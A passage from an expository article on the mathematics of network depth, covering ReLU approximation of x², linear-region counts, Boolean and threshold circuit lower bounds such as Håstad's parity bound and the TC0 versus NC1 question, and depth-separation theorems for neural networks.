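| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.09375 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.090625 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.090234 |

Each layer needs two neurons for the fold and a third to carry the running estimate forward. The estimate is never negative, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged. In the first layer, one neuron can serve two of these purposes, so a network with m layers needs 3m − 1 neurons. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a wider network with up to five neurons per layer. Its number of layers also grows as ½ log₂(1/ε) for an error of ε.

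With a single hidden layer, ten neurons approximate x² to within 0.0025 and a hundred to within 0.000025. Eleven neurons in four layers reduce the error only to 0.001, but 98 neurons in 33 layers would reduce it to about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> in exact arithmetic.

No shallow network can match that, because a straight piece of length ℓ must miss x² by at least ℓ²/8 somewhere. An error of ε therefore takes at least 1/√(8ε) pieces. For an error of one in a million, that means at least 353 neurons in one hidden layer, against 26 in nine layers. For one in a trillion it is more than 353,000 against 56. Yarotsky proved the general version: at a fixed number of hidden layers H, any smooth function that isn't a straight line needs a number of neurons of order at least ε<sup>−1/(2H)</sup>. (He counts the inputs and the output as layers too, so his formula has L − 2 where this one has H.)

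The objection about steepness doesn't apply here, because the slope of x² never exceeds 2 and the steep sawtooths have such small weights that S<sub>s</sub>/4<sup>s</sup> has a slope of only 2<sup>−s</sup>. But the advantage grows exponentially with the number of correct digits, so it is small if only two or three digits are needed.

Products again follow from squares, this time by the identity

xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²]

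To multiply two numbers x and y between 0 and 1, a network can square (x + y)/2, x and y in parallel and combine the results. Ten layers with 87 neurons in total compute xy to within half a millionth. A network can build powers and then polynomials from products, and Yarotsky uses these polynomials to approximate smooth functions in general.

Wider layers fold more times at once. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) uses this to approximate x² with an error of order N<sup>−L</sup>, using width of order N and depth of order L.

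Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Approximation by Function Composition*, generalized the sum used for squares by replacing the tent with any piecewise-linear map of an interval into itself and shrinking each successive term by any fixed factor. They proved that the only smooth functions such a sum can equal are polynomials of degree at most two. For a true quadratic, the error can fall at most fourfold per term, so no other piecewise-linear map improves on the tent's rate. With a smooth map instead, computed using a specially chosen smooth activation, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each iteration. The limit applies only to sums of this form, and ReLU networks can still approximate higher-degree polynomials by multiplying.

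### More inputs, more regions

With several inputs, the pieces are the linear regions of the input space. One hidden layer of n neurons on two inputs divides the plane with n straight lines. The number of regions is largest when no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, and it is then 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2. Forty neurons therefore give at most 821 regions.

Montúfar and colleagues showed how a deep network can beat this by folding each input separately. Suppose a network has two inputs and four hidden layers of ten neurons, again forty in all. In the first layer, five neurons fold the first input into five strips and the other five do the same for the second, so 25 squares land on top of one another. Two more such layers bring the number of stacked squares to 25³ = 15,625. The last layer draws ten lines across the stack, which cut every square in it into 56 regions, so the network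 has 15,625 × 56 = 875,000 regions in total.

Their general lower bound for the largest possible number of regions, with n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons, is

⌊n/n₀⌋<sup>(L−1)n₀</sup> × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀)]

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n neurons. The number grows exponentially with L, but only when the layers are at least twice as wide as the input. With ten inputs and four layers of ten neurons, the rounded fraction is 1 and the formula guarantees just 1,024 regions, whereas one layer of forty neurons can have 1.2 billion.

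Berzal overstates the advantage of depth in concluding from counts like these that deep networks are exponentially more expressive than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. The 875,000 regions are copies, some of them mirrored, of a single pattern with 56 pieces. The network has only 371 parameters, so it cannot set 875,000 pieces independently. Telgarsky made a related point in a 2016 paper, proving that a network with a fixed layout fails on most random labellings of a large enough set of points, even though it can fit an alternating labelling.

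Whether the repetition is useful depends on the target function. Montúfar and colleagues suggested that it might help a network do well on new inputs, since what it learns about one region carries over to the copies. They also trained a network with one layer of 20 neurons and another with two layers of ten to separate two classes of points, and the deeper network followed the boundary more closely. This is thin evidence, since it is a single comparison on a boundary they chose themselves.

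### What random and trained networks do

All these counts are maxima, reached with carefully chosen weights. To study random weights, Maithra Raghu and colleagues proposed measuring trajectory length in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). They take a curve through the input space, such as a circle through two pictures, and measure how long it is after each layer. In the sawtooth, each tent doubles the distance that the output travels up and down. Raghu and colleagues proved that in random networks, too, the expected length grows exponentially with depth when the starting weights are large enough. Width affects only the base of the exponential. *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the number of times neurons switch along the curve is proportional to trajectory length, based on experiments with an activation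 that is a straight ramp between −1 and 1 and flat outside.

Depth alone doesn't guarantee exponentially many pieces. Hanin and Rolnick proved that in ReLU networks with the usual random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of neurons, whether they sit in one layer or in ten.

Their explanation starts from a single neuron, which adds a break wherever its weighted sum crosses zero. To add many breaks, the sum has to cross zero many times, which it can do only if it changes very fast or if its small swings are all centred on exactly the right level. In the sawtooth, every swing passes through ½, where the next layer has its kink. With random weights, the sum changes at a moderate rate and the bias is arbitrary, so a typical neuron adds about one break wherever it is in the network. For random networks with one input,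 *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner, 2025) later showed that, as the layers become infinitely wide, the expected number of regions is the number of neurons plus one, up to terms that are small by comparison.

In a follow-up, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick extended the result to several inputs. With N neurons and n₀ inputs, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)<sup>n₀</sup>/n₀!, where T depends on how steep the neurons' sums are and how tightly the biases cluster, but not directly on depth. For three hidden layers of 32 neurons, the gap between possible and typical is wide:

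| | Possible | Typical at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Along a line | at most 35,937 | about 96 |
| In a plane | at least 34.7 million | about 4,608 |

Larger starting weights stretch a trajectory more, but they also make the biases smaller by comparison. Multiplying every weight by c gives the same regions as dividing the biases in layer k by c<sup>k</sup>. Hanin and Rolnick conjectured that the total number of regions therefore stays about the same, and in their experiments it hardly depended on the starting scale, so a longer trajectory need not pass through more regions.

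Training added few of the missing regions in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments. As networks learned to recognise handwritten digits, reaching 95–98% accuracy on new images, the number of regions along a line fell slightly, then recovered, and stayed close to the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick also tried tasks where more regions should help, such as memorising random labels for thousands of points in the plane. The count rose with the amount to memorise, but only by a small factor, and when the task became too hard, training failed instead of producing many more regions. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, notes that the shallow networks in some of their experiments had slightly more regions than the deep ones.

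Even the number of regions in a trained network may overstate the complexity of the function it computes. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reports that earlier analyses found many neighbouring regions with nearly the same linear function. Hanin and Rolnick suspected that depth may help more by affecting training than by increasing what a network can express. Their region counts do not settle this, because two networks with the same number of regions can differ in where those regions lie and in how useful the resulting function is.

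Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, restricted the weights to preserve the folds, so that a network of depth d has exactly 2<sup>d</sup> pieces from initialization through the end of training. On convex functions of one input, such as x², the fits were several orders of magnitude more accurate than those of networks that started from ordinary random weights. The extension to several inputs and non-convex functions was only preliminary.

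## What do Boolean circuits show about depth?

The sawtooth's advantage from depth relies on ever finer scales of a real number. Bits have no finer scales, so if depth saves neurons on bits, it must do so another way. Complexity theorists were studying whether depth helps with bits long before deep learning, using circuits instead of neural networks.

A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit. A Boolean circuit computes it with simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips a bit. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Here AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs, and NOT gates on the input bits are not counted.

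One hidden layer can compute every Boolean function. For each input on which the function is 1, an AND gate recognises exactly that input, and an OR gate at the output combines them. For the exclusive-or this gives (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). With 100 bits, however, the hidden layer may need up to 2<sup>100</sup> gates. As with universal approximation, the open question is cost. (Papers on circuits count the output gate as a layer, so their "depth k" means k − 1 hidden layers.)

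### Most functions are expensive at any depth

In 1949 Claude Shannon used a counting argument to show that most Boolean functions need very large circuits. A function of n bits is a table of 2<sup>n</sup> outputs, so there are 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup> functions. Specifying a function of 20 bits takes 1,048,576 yes-or-no choices.

In a circuit of 30,000 two-input gates, each gate is one of 16 types, and each of its inputs comes from one of the 20 bits or from another gate. Describing a gate therefore takes about 34 yes-or-no choices, and describing the circuit takes about 1,012,000. That is too few choices to specify every function, so all but a tiny fraction of the functions need more than 30,000 gates. For n bits, almost all functions need on the order of 2<sup>n</sup>/n gates. Gates with more inputs take longer to describe, but the number needed still grows exponentially.

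Like the earlier count of pyramid patterns, this one applies at every depth, so extra layers can make only special functions cheap.

Counting doesn't identify a specific function that needs many gates, and finding one is very hard. In early November 2026, *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) reported the best known lower bound for a function computable in polynomial time as about 3.5n gates, or about 70 gates for 20 bits. Weis has since proved a bound that grows faster than any multiple of n, and Zhou (2026) proved it a different way in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*. Both results are still far below exponential. Researchers have proved much more about circuits with few layers.

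### Parity

The parity of n bits, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd, is the worst case for a single hidden layer. If an AND gate ignored one of the bits, flipping that bit would change the parity but not the gate's output, so the gate would sometimes output 1 when the parity is 0. Every AND gate must therefore read all n bits, so it recognises only one input, and the circuit needs 2<sup>n−1</sup> AND gates.

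A deep circuit can instead compute parity by combining the bits in pairs with exclusive-or, then combining the results in pairs, until one bit remains. This works because the parity of a list is the exclusive-or of the parities of its two halves. For 1,024 bits, it takes ten rounds and 1,023 exclusive-ors.

There are intermediate designs too. With two hidden layers, a circuit can split 1,024 bits into 32 blocks of 32, find the parity of each block, and then find the parity of the 32 results. It computes each block's parity as an AND of ORs and the final parity as an OR of ANDs. The two adjacent layers of ANDs then merge into one. For 1,024 bits this method gives:

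| Hidden layers | Block size | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 9 × 10<sup>307</sup> |
| 2 | 32 | about 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| 5 | 4 | 5,449 |
| 10 | 2 | 4,091 |

With h hidden layers, the blocks have n<sup>1/h</sup> bits, and the number of gates grows roughly exponentially with block size. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that no AND/OR circuit with the same number of layers can do much better. For each h, there is a constant c > 0 such that, for large n, a circuit with h hidden layers needs at least 2 to the power c·n<sup>1/h</sup> gates to compute parity.

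The proof removes one layer at a time by fixing most of the input bits at random. Suppose a circuit contains an OR of many ANDs, each with at most ten inputs, and only one bit in a thousand is left free. Many of the ANDs become 0, and what remains can usually be evaluated by reading a few of the free bits one after another. The version of Håstad's switching lemma used in Wesonga's *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) implies that the chance of needing more than six bits is at most one in a million. A function that needs only six can be written as either a small OR of ANDs or a small AND of ORs. The proof can therefore switch the two layers nearest the inputs from one form to the other, and one of them then merges with the next layer, as in the block construction.

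Parity does not simplify in this way, because fixing any number of its bits leaves parity or its opposite on the remaining bits. After h − 1 rounds, a small circuit would have shrunk to one hidden layer whose gates each read only a few bits, and such a circuit cannot compute the parity of the remaining bits.

Wesonga checked the whole argument with the proof assistant Lean. The constants are far from optimal. For two hidden layers, the bound in Wesonga's theorem doesn't rule out even a single gate until n passes 33 million. So apart from the first row, the table gives the network sizes from one construction, and nobody has proved that they are the minimum for 1,024 bits.

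Håstad also proved that for each number of hidden layers, there is a function that AND/OR circuits of that depth can compute with polynomially many gates. With one layer fewer, the same function needs more than polynomially many. These functions are trees of alternating ANDs and ORs, which Michael Sipser introduced in 1983.

For decades nobody could prove a stronger bound than Håstad's for any explicit function. In October 2026 OpenAI proved one for two hidden layers, using a function that needs more than 2<sup>A√n</sup> gates for every constant A once n is large enough. The improvement grows extremely slowly with n (*What the Machine Invented*, 2026). Li and Zhong (2026), in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, then raised the exponent from order n<sup>1/h</sup> to order (n log n)<sup>1/h</sup> for h ≥ 2 hidden layers. With a million input bits and two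 hidden layers, this makes the exponent about 4.5 times larger, ignoring constants.

### Neurons that can count

Parity depends only on the sum s of the bits, and a neuron starts by computing a weighted sum. One hidden layer of n ReLU neurons is therefore enough:

parity = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … ± 2·ReLU(s − n + 1)

This function zigzags between 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. With three ones, for example, it gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. For 1,024 bits it takes 1,024 neurons, while a single hidden layer of AND gates would take about 10<sup>308</sup> gates.

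Depth still saves neurons here. The ten-fold sawtooth is 0 at even multiples of 1/1,024 and 1 at odd ones, so applying it to s/1,024 gives the parity with 20 neurons in ten hidden layers, though training may not find these weights. The shallow network already needs few neurons, so the saving is nowhere near Håstad's exponential gap. His theorem doesn't carry over to neurons because they can add their inputs, which its gates cannot do. A lower bound on depth applies to a particular type of unit and may not hold for another.

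Replacing a threshold gate's step with a slope can reduce the number of connections a network needs. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum reaches some limit and 0 otherwise, so it passes on only one bit about the count, whereas a ReLU neuron can pass on the whole count. If one ReLU neuron computes s and a second hidden layer of 1,024 neurons computes the zigzag, the network has 3,072 connections, compared with about a million when every neuron reads all the bits. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) proves that sigmoid networks with two hidden layers can also compute parity, or any other function of the number of ones, with a number of connections proportional to n. Threshold networks of any fixed depth cannot compute parity with so few connections.

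### Threshold circuits

Threshold circuits, built entirely from threshold gates, are the closest classical model to neural networks. A threshold gate with m inputs acts as an AND if its threshold is m and as an OR if its threshold is 1. A circuit can compute the parity of n bits with one hidden layer of n threshold gates, which test whether the number of 1s in the input is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to n. The output gate adds their results with alternating signs.

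Since parity now takes few gates, proving that depth matters requires a harder function. In 1993, András Hajnal, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues found one that takes two lists of n bits, counts the positions where both lists have a 1, and returns the parity of that count. A circuit with two hidden layers can compute it with 2n + 1 gates: n ANDs, n thresholds on the number of ANDs that are on, and the output. With one hidden layer and small weights (whole numbers of size at most polynomial in n), computing it takes exponentially many gates.

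The proof treats the output gate as a weighted vote of the hidden gates. If the vote is always right and the weights add up to W, at least one hidden gate must match the function on more than half the inputs, by a margin of order 1/W. But every threshold gate with small weights matches this function on half the inputs, to within an exponentially small margin. W must therefore be exponentially large, and since each weight in the vote is small, the circuit needs exponentially many hidden gates.

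Exponential lower bounds still hold for circuits in which only the output gate may use large weights. *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) describes a function F that such a circuit can compute with one hidden layer and few gates. Deciding whether F is 1 on both of two separate inputs, however, takes a number of gates exponential in √n. With another hidden layer, few gates are enough, because the circuit can compute F on each input and feed both results into an AND.

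When all the weights are unrestricted, the bounds for one hidden layer become much weaker. Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams proved in 2016 that some function computable in polynomial time needs about n<sup>1.5</sup> gates. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, raised the exponent to just under 2.5, but for a function in E<sup>NP</sup>, a very large class of problems that may take exponential time even with instant answers to questions in NP. They found a way to estimate how often two such circuits disagree that is slightly faster than trying all 2<sup>n</sup> inputs, then used a method of Williams to turn that algorithm into a lower bound. Both bounds are only polynomial in n, and Chen and colleagues call proving lower bounds for these circuits "one of the frontier questions in complexity theory".

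Beyond one hidden layer, the main results for unrestricted weights concern connections. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved in 1997 that threshold circuits with h hidden layers need about

n<sup>1 + c<sup>−(h+1)</sup></sup>, with c ≈ 2.41,

connections to compute parity. For a million bits, and without the constants, this is 2.7 million connections with two hidden layers. With nine, it is only 0.2% more than the number of bits. Roei Tell and coauthors proved a bound of the same form for a function that AND/OR circuits compute with one more layer and a number of connections proportional to n. Their result shows that one extra layer can make up for weaker gates, but the saving is small.

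The central question is whether TC<sup>0</sup> equals NC<sup>1</sup>. TC<sup>0</sup> contains the functions that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute. It matters for language models because a transformer with a fixed number of layers is roughly such a circuit. NC<sup>1</sup> contains the functions that circuits can compute when their depth may grow like log n but their gates have only two inputs, as in the tournament for parity. Every function in TC<sup>0</sup> is also in NC<sup>1</sup>. If some function in NC<sup>1</sup> were outside TC<sup>0</sup>, no fixed number of layers could compute it at polynomial size.

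Nobody had settled this by mid-November 2026, despite the series of AI proofs in related areas. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists OpenAI's results as of 7 October, includes the bound for AND/OR circuits with two hidden layers but has no title about TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup>.

The proof may not need a large lower bound. The open-problem page *TC0 wires* explains that it would be enough to prove bounds of the same form as the one for parity, with c as close to 1 as we like, for one of the hardest functions in NC<sup>1</sup>. Some of these functions can be split into smaller copies of the same problem. If they had threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, applying those circuits to the smaller copies would give deeper circuits, still of constant depth, with barely more connections than inputs. Ruling out the deeper circuits would therefore rule out the original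 ones.

### Natural proofs

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained in the 1990s why the usual methods stop making progress. A typical lower-bound proof identifies a property that no function with a small circuit has, and shows that the hard function has it. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if a fair share of all functions have the property and a reasonably fast algorithm can check for it, given the function's full table of outputs.

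Such a property would be a test for randomness that random tables often pass and the tables of functions with small circuits never pass. Cryptographers have designed pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits but whose tables no efficient test should be able to distinguish from random ones. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold designed some that TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can compute. If these are secure, no natural proof can show that a function lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>. This limit doesn't apply to Håstad's method because AND/OR circuits with few layers are too weak to compute functions like these.

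This obstacle rules out only one style of proof. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which is a lower bound for circuits that add and multiply numbers. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) points out that both proofs end with a diagonalization, an argument that constructs a function to differ from every small circuit in turn, and that this should let them avoid the obstacle. The result doesn't decide whether TC<sup>0</sup> equals NC<sup>1</sup>.

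### A product that needs depth only if it is exact

*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) avoids the obstacle differently, by letting the output be a real number. The paper's function assigns a prime to each bit, multiplies the primes whose bits are 1, and takes the square root. If the primes are 2, 3 and 5, the bits (1, 1, 0) give √6.

A deep network can build up the product one bit at a time. If a is the product so far, x the next bit and p its prime, the next layer computes

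ReLU(a − Mx) + ReLU(√p·a − M(1 − x))

where M is so large that it switches off whichever neuron doesn't match the bit. This takes n hidden layers with two neurons each, plus at most n − 1 more per layer to carry forward the bits that the network has not used yet.

The lower bound comes from counting paths from the inputs and biases to the output. Each path contributes either the product of the weights along it or nothing, depending on the bits and on which neurons are on, so every output is a sum of some of these products. The 2<sup>n</sup> square roots are independent, meaning none is a combination of the others with rational coefficients. A network with P paths can produce at most P independent values, so it needs at least 2<sup>n</sup> paths. Krishnan and Mossel state this as w<sup>d</sup> of order at least 2<sup>n</sup>, for width w and a depth d that includes the output layer.

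For 20 bits, counting the paths directly shows that a network needs at least 49,933 neurons if it has one hidden layer, or at least 224 per layer if it has two. For 100 bits, a network with two hidden layers must be at least 10<sup>14</sup> neurons wide, while one with 100 hidden layers needs only about 5,000 neurons in total.

But the bound holds only for exact computation with infinite precision. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the logarithm of this function is a weighted sum of the bits. The network then only has to approximate the exponential of that single number, which one hidden layer can do with straight line segments. For 20 bits, 110 neurons are enough to get within 1% of the correct value on every input. Krishnan and Mossel note that TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can even compute the first n binary digits of such products.

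They also showed why the same result would be difficult to prove for functions that output a single bit. Two ReLU neurons can simulate a threshold gate, so if ReLU networks with limited-precision weights needed more than constant depth to compute such a function at polynomial width, the function would lie outside TC<sup>0</sup>.

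## Can one extra layer save exponentially many neurons?

Nobody has proved that a second hidden layer can save exponentially many gates in threshold circuits with unrestricted weights, but *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) proves that it can save exponentially many neurons in neural networks with real-valued inputs. For every large enough number of inputs d, the paper constructs a function and a probability distribution of inputs. A network with two hidden layers and a width of order d<sup>19/4</sup> can compute the function, but a network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error over that distribution above a fixed constant unless its width grows exponentially with d. This holds even if the shallow network has arbitrarily large weights and different neurons use different activation functions.

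### A neuron's frequencies lie on a line

Like Barron's theorem, the proof uses the Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves. A neuron's output is constant in every direction perpendicular to its weights w, so all its waves run along w, and their frequencies lie on one line through the origin. The frequencies of a network with one hidden layer of N neurons therefore all lie on N such lines.

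Let φ be a function whose square is the probability density of the inputs. The mean squared error between a network f and a target g is then the integral of |fφ − gφ|², which stays the same when fφ and gφ are replaced by their Fourier transforms. Eldan and Shamir chose φ so that its Fourier transform is constant on a ball of volume 1 and zero outside it. Multiplying f by φ therefore widens each line of frequencies into a tube with the same radius as the ball.

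In high dimensions, a tube covers almost none of the space. On a sphere around the origin with twice the tube's radius, the tube covers two opposite caps, each reaching 30° from the tube's axis. With two inputs, the caps make up a third of the circle, but with 50 inputs they make up about 2 × 10<sup>−16</sup> of the sphere. A trillion neurons would leave more than 99.9% of it uncovered, and they would cover an even smaller share of larger spheres.

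A radial function depends only on the distance from the origin. Its Fourier transform is radial too, so its strength spreads evenly over all directions. If a fixed share of that strength lies beyond twice the tube's radius, a network with one hidden layer misses nearly all of that share, whatever its weights are. Barron's theorem had already suggested that such functions might be hard to approximate, because their constant C typically grows exponentially with d.

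To get enough high frequencies, Eldan and Shamir divided the region between two spheres into thin shells, their number of order d², and gave each shell the value 1 or −1, or 0 where the probability density is too small. The sharp edges of a thin shell require high frequencies. The high frequencies of different shells could cancel, but with random signs they don't cancel on average. At least one choice of signs therefore works, though the proof doesn't identify which one.

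Two hidden layers can approximate this function easily. The first approximates the square of each input by connecting points on its graph with straight lines, and the squares add up to |x|². The second takes this single number and approximates a function that alternates between 1 and −1 from one shell to the next.

### Polynomials on a sphere

Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, gave a much shorter proof with a more natural distribution. The input is a pair of points x and y, drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the target is

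F(x, y) = sin(πd³ x·y)

where x·y = x₁y₁ + … + x<sub>d</sub>y<sub>d</sub>. With d = 50, x·y mostly lies between about −0.14 and 0.14, and the sine crosses zero some 35,000 times in that range. A polynomial of degree below d² = 2,500 has fewer than 2,500 zeros, so it has the wrong sign on nearly half of these swings. A good approximation of F therefore needs parts of very high degree.

A single neuron contributes little to these parts. On the sphere there are N independent polynomial patterns of degree n, and the degree-n part of F is an equal mixture of the products Y(x)Y(y), one for each pattern Y. The degree-n part of a neuron is one pattern in x times one pattern in y, so its correlation with the degree-n part of F is at most 1/√N. With 50 inputs and n = 2,500, N is about 3 × 10<sup>102</sup>.

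Huge weights could make up for such a tiny correlation, so Daniely limits them to 2<sup>d</sup>. By his formula, a network with one hidden layer and 50 inputs then needs at least 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> neurons to get the mean squared error below 0.0003. His construction with two hidden layers reaches that error with about a trillion neurons. As d grows, the shallow network's width must grow like 2 to a power of order d log d, while the deeper network's grows like d<sup>5</sup>.

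In October 2026, Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira adapted the method to standard normal inputs in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks Under Gaussian Measure*, using the target sin(4π√d |x|²). They checked the theorems in Lean. Because the target is radial, rotating a neuron doesn't change its correlation with the target, so averaging the neuron over all rotations doesn't either. But the averaging shrinks the neuron's degree-n part to √K<sub>n</sub> times its original size, where K<sub>n</sub> is the average n-th power of one coordinate of a random unit vector.

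Their lower bound on the number of neurons is of order 2<sup>d/4</sup> when the neurons' outputs are of moderate size. For 50 inputs, that is only about 5,800 before constants. However, their formula for K<sub>n</sub> is exactly 2<sup>−(d−1)</sup> when n = d, which raises the figure to about 24 million. Two hidden layers need a width of order d<sup>7/2</sup> for a fixed error.

### Gentle functions

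The functions in all three proofs oscillate rapidly. With 50 inputs, Daniely's sine has slopes of up to about 390,000. In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019) asked whether the large number of inputs was what made these functions hard to approximate.

If a function with maximum slope L is hard to approximate to within ε, dividing it by L reduces the maximum slope to 1, but the accuracy that is hard to reach becomes ε/L. Stretching the input space by a factor of L also reduces the maximum slope to 1 and keeps the accuracy at ε, but the inputs then lie L times further from the origin. A gap that comes from the input dimension d alone must therefore hold with the slope, the accuracy and the radius of the input domain all fixed.

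For radial functions there is no such gap. Safran, Eldan and Shamir proved that one hidden layer can approximate any radial function with slope at most 1 on the unit ball, to within ε at every point, with a width of

exp(O(ε<sup>−9</sup> log(d/ε)))

For fixed ε this is polynomial in d, but the degree is of order ε<sup>−9</sup>, or about a billion for ε = 0.1, although they thought a smaller power might be possible. For fixed d, a width polynomial in 1/ε is enough. But no width polynomial in both d and 1/ε works for every such function, provided the weights are at most exponential in d. Daniely's sine, scaled down to a moderate slope, is a counterexample at an accuracy of order 1/d³.

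Hsu, Sanford and colleagues showed in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021) that the function need not be radial if error is averaged over inputs spread evenly through the cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. A wave with frequency ω contributes |ω|² times its squared strength to a function's mean squared slope. If the slope is at most L, the waves with |ω| above L/ε have a total squared strength of at most ε², so we can drop them.

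Each coordinate of a frequency on the cube is a multiple of a fixed step, so a frequency of limited length has only a limited number of non-zero coordinates. The number of remaining waves grows like a power of d, with an exponent of order (L/ε)², and one hidden layer can build each of them. Hsu and colleagues even fix the hidden neurons at random and choose only the output weights. They also proved that approximating some function of slope L this way takes almost as many neurons.

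Their result doesn't cover other distributions. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks: Separating the Dimension from the Accuracy*, found an exponential gap with the slope, accuracy and radius all fixed. The inputs lie inside the unit ball, and most are very close to one of exponentially many points.

The target function is based on one that Hajnal, Maass and colleagues used for threshold circuits, the parity of the number of positions where two lists of bits both have a 1. Certain random ways of scrambling the two lists leave this parity unchanged. If a shallow network were right on most inputs, averaging its outputs over many scrambled versions of an input would give a network that is right on every input. The averaged network still has one hidden layer, so the known lower bound for threshold circuits applies to it.

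| Result | Inputs | Target | Weights of the shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir, 2015 | heavy-tailed distribution | shells of 1 and −1 | unrestricted |
| Daniely, 2017 | two points on a sphere | fast sine | at most 2<sup>d</sup> |
| Safran and colleagues, 2024 | clusters in the unit ball | gentle, built from a parity | at most exponential |
| Bortolotto and colleagues, 2026 | standard normal | fast sine | less than exponential |

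Only Eldan and Shamir put no limit on the weights, and their inputs can be arbitrarily far from the origin. Simply excluding the distant inputs would break their proof, because a network with unrestricted weights can grow very steeply far from the origin, and all of its error might be on the excluded inputs.

### Beyond two hidden layers

None of these proofs shows that networks with more than one hidden layer would need exponentially many neurons. Telgarsky's sawtooth proof does, but its deep network gains layers as the problem grows. For about ten years after 2015, nobody could prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network had at least two hidden layers.

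Part of the reason was the choice of functions. In *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) showed that, for radial functions under radial distributions that meet some mild conditions, if a network of polynomial width and any fixed depth can approximate the function, then one with two hidden layers and polynomial width can too. Those two layers compute the distance from the origin and then a function of it, so further layers add little.

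In August 2026, Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, closed the gap at every depth. For all d ≥ 2 and k ≥ 2, there is a function with values between 0 and 1 and slope at most 1, together with a distribution of inputs, such that:

- A network with k hidden layers of width at most a constant times d<sup>4</sup> computes the function exactly.
- Any network with k − 1 hidden layers and width at most 2<sup>d</sup>/(2d(k − 1)) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights are.

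The proof starts from a function that is hard for a network without hidden layers, the tent 1 − |x₁| on the cube from −1 to 1. Such a network computes a linear function plus a constant, and its best fit to the tent is the constant ½, with a mean squared error of 1/12.

The next step puts a complete small copy of this function in a tiny cube around each of the 2<sup>d</sup> points whose coordinates are all ½ or −½. A single hidden layer can find the nearest of these points, subtract it from the input and magnify the difference. For example, with two inputs and a magnification of 10, the layer turns (0.53, −0.48), which is near (0.5, −0.5), into (0.3, 0.2). The tent then gives 0.7. For 50 inputs, the layer needs only 200 neurons to make 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup>, copies.

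Without further changes, one hidden layer of six neurons could fit all these copies, because they depend only on x₁ and line up in two groups, around x₁ = ½ and x₁ = −½. Safran shifts each cube slightly, by at most 1/3,200 in any coordinate when d = 50, so that no hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on) touches more than d of the cubes. No arrangement could lower that limit, because some hyperplane passes through any d points.

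The same hidden layer has to undo the shifts, so it computes parities of many random subsets of the coordinates' signs. Small weighted sums of these parities give the shifts. About 707,000 subsets are enough for 50 inputs, by the estimate in the proof. Each parity takes 100 neurons, so the layer has about 71 million neurons.

### Merging the first layer

Now suppose we fit the copies with a network that has one hidden layer of width w. Each neuron switches on or off along one hyperplane, which touches at most d cubes, so the w hyperplanes together touch at most wd cubes. In every other cube, each neuron stays either on or off throughout, so the hidden layer is linear there and merges with the output layer, as the linear layers did earlier. On such a cube the network computes a linear function plus a constant, so its mean squared error is at least 1/12.

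With 50 inputs and a million neurons, the hyperplanes touch at most 50 million of the 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> cubes, or one in 22 million. The network therefore does almost no better than always outputting ½. To get an error below 1/24, the hyperplanes would have to touch at least half the cubes, which takes more than 11 trillion neurons.

For deeper networks, Safran applies the copying layer again. Each tiny cube then contains 2<sup>d</sup> still tinier cubes, each with its own tent. A network with two hidden layers loses its first layer on every large cube that the layer's hyperplanes miss, and what remains there is a network with one hidden layer facing the previous problem. After j rounds of copying, a network with j hidden layers of width w has a mean squared error of at least

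(1/12) · (1 − wd/2<sup>d</sup>)<sup>j</sup>

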